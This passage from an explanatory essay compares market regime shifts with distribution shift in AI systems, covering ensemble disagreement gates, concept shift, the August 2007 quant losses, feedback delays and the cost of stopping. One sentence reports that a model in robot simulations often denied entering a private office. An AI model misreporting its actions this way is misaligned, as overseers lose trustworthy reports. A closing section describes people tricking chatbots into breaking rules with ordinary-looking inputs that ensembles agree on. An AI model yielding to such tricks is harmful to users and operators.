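These results all come from backtests, which replay past prices and calculate what a strategy would have earned. One year of daily returns gives the Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1. If someone tries 20 unrelated strategies with no merit on the same year of data, the best will typically have a ratio of about 1.9. Xiong's best threshold raised the ratio from 0.57 to 0.85. That comparison is less noisy than the standard error suggests, because both portfolios hold the same shares, but choosing the threshold after seeing the results could easily account for the gain.

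Longer tests are also less informative than they seem. Sanderink's forecasts cover the next 20 trading days, so the outcomes for neighbouring days overlap, and the final 14 months provide only about as much information as 14 independent observations. Over those months the median rank correlation between forecasts and returns was 0.017, down from 0.091 in the development period and below the pass mark of 0.04 that Sanderink had set in advance.

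All 30 shares in Asadi and Safabakhsh's test were still trading in May 2026, so the sample includes no company that failed. Backtests like this are fairly useful for comparing warning signals on the same history, but they are weak evidence of future profits.

### Familiar inputs with a new meaning

Sanderink also tested the same kind of score on photographs, which gives one direct comparison between markets and an ordinary AI task. Most of the other differences below are inferred from separate studies, because nobody has measured these differences within a single study.

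In markets, the right response often changes while the inputs still look familiar. Suppose five networks learn from a calm period in which prices usually recovered after a fall. Their data include 100 months in which prices fell by 5%, and in the months that followed, prices rose by an average of 2%, with a standard deviation of 5%. All five networks learn to buy after such a fall. Even if each had trained on a different sample from that period, its estimate of the gain would typically be about half a percentage point from 2%, since 5/√100 = 0.5.

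Then a lasting decline begins, and prices fall by 5% every month. At the end of each month, the networks receive a 5% fall as input, which is common in their training data, and they all predict a gain of about 2%. The gate therefore stays open. If the fund buys $10,000 of shares at the end of each of the first five months, its $50,000 of purchases are worth $42,982 at the end of the sixth. Every forecast is about 7 percentage points too high, but the disagreement never rises because all the networks make the same error.

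A gate that checked forecasts against results would have done better. A single miss of 7 points is unremarkable when monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 points, but the average of two such misses is almost two standard errors from zero. Selling after the second miss would have limited the loss to $1,475. Giving the networks the six-month return as well might also have helped, because a fall of 26% would have been unlike anything in the calm period and might have made them disagree.

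Sanderink proves a limit on what any score based only on inputs can do. Let δ be the total variation distance between the inputs in two regimes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the regimes are equally likely, then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

for every score that fixed models compute from the inputs, including their disagreement. If δ is 0.2, no such score can exceed 60%. If the inputs do not change at all, none can beat guessing.

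In the test with photographs, Sanderink averaged predicted errors over 10,000 images. The average detected damaged images with an AUROC of 0.955, but the AUROC was exactly 0.5 when only the correct labels changed.

The ranking failures of 2021 and 2024 resemble the test with changed labels, although inputs other than volatility may have shifted. Some market changes are visible in the inputs. Qin and colleagues show market indicators for a cryptocurrency jumping to unfamiliar values in late 2022, which they attribute to sharp rises in US interest rates. AI systems also meet concept shift, as when the expert in the wiping task switched from a straight path to a zigzag. Still, a moved camera or a new object changes a robot's input directly, and disagreement detected most failures in the altered household scenes. Hidden changes probably account for a larger share of the problems in markets than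 in AI systems, but no study has counted them.

### Disagreement about noise

Market returns are mostly noise, so forecasts can differ widely even when the regime has not changed. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of returns over about three months, issued between April and July 2026. Seven AI advisors, all based on Google's Gemini models but with different instructions, contributed to each forecast. The table sorts the forecasts by how much the advisors disagreed and gives the average error in percentage points:

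| Disagreement | Advisors' average forecast | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

Disagreement is a less useful warning than the errors in the first column suggest. As disagreement rose, a forecast of no change, which uses none of the advisors' opinions, got worse at almost the same rate. The advisors disagreed most about volatile assets, whose prices are hard for anyone to predict. A gate based on their disagreement would mostly have avoided those assets, which a trader can identify from past prices alone.

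Accepting the 25% of forecasts with the lowest past volatility gave an average error of 7.97 points, compared with 10.31 for the 25% with the least disagreement. However, this advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four rounds of forecasts. Ramdowar founded the company behind the advisors, so commercial bias probably doesn't explain the unflattering result.

Averaging scores over many shares leaves much of the noise, because shares move together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 84 of them, about the number in Sanderink's test, reduces noise only as much as averaging about 5 independent scores, by the same formula as for correlated forecasters. The average still has 46% of the standard deviation of a single score, and infinitely many shares would only reduce this to 45%. Averaging over 10,000 unrelated photographs would reduce it to 1%, which helps explain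 why the score worked so well on damaged images.

Disagreement may also carry information about returns. *Deep incremental learning models for financial temporal tabular datasets with distribution shifts* (2023) cites research showing that shares investors disagree about do worse than others in rising markets and better in falling ones. The study therefore uses disagreement between its models as a stand-in for disagreement between investors, and buys the shares its models disagree about most as a hedge. A gate that blocked those purchases would remove the hedge.

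Disagreement can be useful despite noise, as in the El Niño forecasts, where it rose along with the errors. But the researchers could average those results over many simulated climates, while a trader has only one market history.

### Other traders and August 2007

A profitable trading pattern attracts competitors whose trades weaken it, whereas a cup keeps its shape when robots learn to grasp it. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the winners. Before trading costs, its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. They attribute the decline partly to competition and argue that funds borrowed more to keep their returns up.

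In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative funds suffered large losses at the same time, although the firms had built their strategies separately. A simulated strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on three consecutive days, then gained 5.92% on the fourth.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and began closing positions too, which moved prices further. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' accounts, so this is a hypothesis, but it fits the sudden recovery on the fourth day.

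A gate that compared several of these strategies would probably have stayed open, because they selected similar shares. Their agreement was part of the danger, since it meant many funds would try to sell the same shares at once. By contrast, when two robots agree on how to hold a cup, their agreement does not make the cup harder to hold.

Many backtests leave out the effect of a policy's own trades on the market. In *MetaTrader*, Niu, Li and Li (2022) train a policy to choose among trading specialists and assume that its trades hardly influence the market. That assumption is reasonable for a small investor, but not for a large fund or for many small investors who use the same model.

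### How soon a mistake shows

A trader usually learns the result of a decision from public prices, so methods such as adaptive conformal inference can update a threshold regularly. Prices also show what a blocked trade would have earned, at least if the trade is too small to move them. Sanderink's gate can therefore keep scoring the rankings while the fund is out of the market and reopen when they improve, whereas stopping a robot prevents anyone from observing whether its next movement would have worked.

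The feedback is still slower than one might expect from daily prices. Each outcome in Sanderink's main score takes 20 trading days to arrive. A version that used partial results raised the alarm about 25 trading days earlier in the median case. The delay is longer for forecasts that cover a whole quarter. When Ramdowar's advisors issued their fourth round, only one of the 696 earlier outcomes was known. Even a prompt result may not be very informative, because a loss can be due to bad luck, as in the 590-day example.

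Harm from an AI agent can go unnoticed. An agent may disclose a private document without anyone tracing the later damage to the disclosure, and in the robot simulations a model often denied having entered a private office. A threshold that adapts to reported errors would then loosen when it should tighten.

### The cost of stopping

A trader can often sell part of a position within minutes, and selling half removes about half the risk. Many physical and digital actions cannot be scaled back in this way. For example, a drone cannot partly land, and an agent that stops halfway through moving records between databases may leave both unusable.

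But selling costs the most when many others are selling. In August 2007, a fund using the simulated strategy, with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of capital and half of those positions bets against shares, would have lost about 25% of its capital in three days. If it had kept its positions, the rebound would have reduced the loss to about 7%. A fund that closed everything on the third day would have missed the rebound and added to the selling. Keeping the positions was also dangerous, because nobody knew that prices would recover the next day, and lenders can force a fund to sell.

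The backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut resembles a market in which everyone tries to sell at once. In both cases, a fallback that works for one user works less well when everyone needs it. The resemblance is only partial, because a company can hire more support staff, while a seller needs a willing buyer.

### Whether the past returns

Markets have gone through many booms, slumps and volatile periods, so data from an earlier episode may help in a later one. Macrì and colleagues assume a fixed set of regimes that can return, and Asadi and Safabakhsh's system depends on finding similar past periods. Such a system could keep a separate threshold for each regime.

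It is less clear how closely market regimes repeat. Sanderink links the 2021 failure to the surge in "meme stocks", shares that became popular on social media, and the 2024 failure to a shift of investment towards AI companies. Data from one would not necessarily have helped with the other. In Qin and colleagues' test on Bitcoin, the fallback was in control most of the time, and its share of the time grew over the months, so fewer and fewer conditions resembled the training data. Asadi and Safabakhsh warn that learned switching becomes unreliable in regimes that training did not cover.

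Like market regimes, some conditions that deployed AI systems meet, such as rain and darkness, recur. But once someone has noticed a new condition, a robot maker can often recreate it by dimming the lights or buying the unfamiliar object, and then collect as many examples as needed, whereas nobody can rerun the market of August 2007 with different trades.

### AI systems that face opponents

The shifts that AI systems meet are most like changes of market regime when people are trying to defeat the system. Fraudsters and people who try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules change their methods when a defence works, much as traders do when a pattern becomes known. They also have a reason to make harmful inputs look ordinary, and the members of an ensemble are likely to agree on such inputs. If many companies use the same model, one successful trick may work against all of them.

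For such systems, low disagreement is probably about as weak a reassurance as it is in trading, although no study has compared the two. A record of outcomes matters more, but it is harder to keep than a trader's because fraudsters try to hide the losses they cause, whereas losing trades appear in the accounts.
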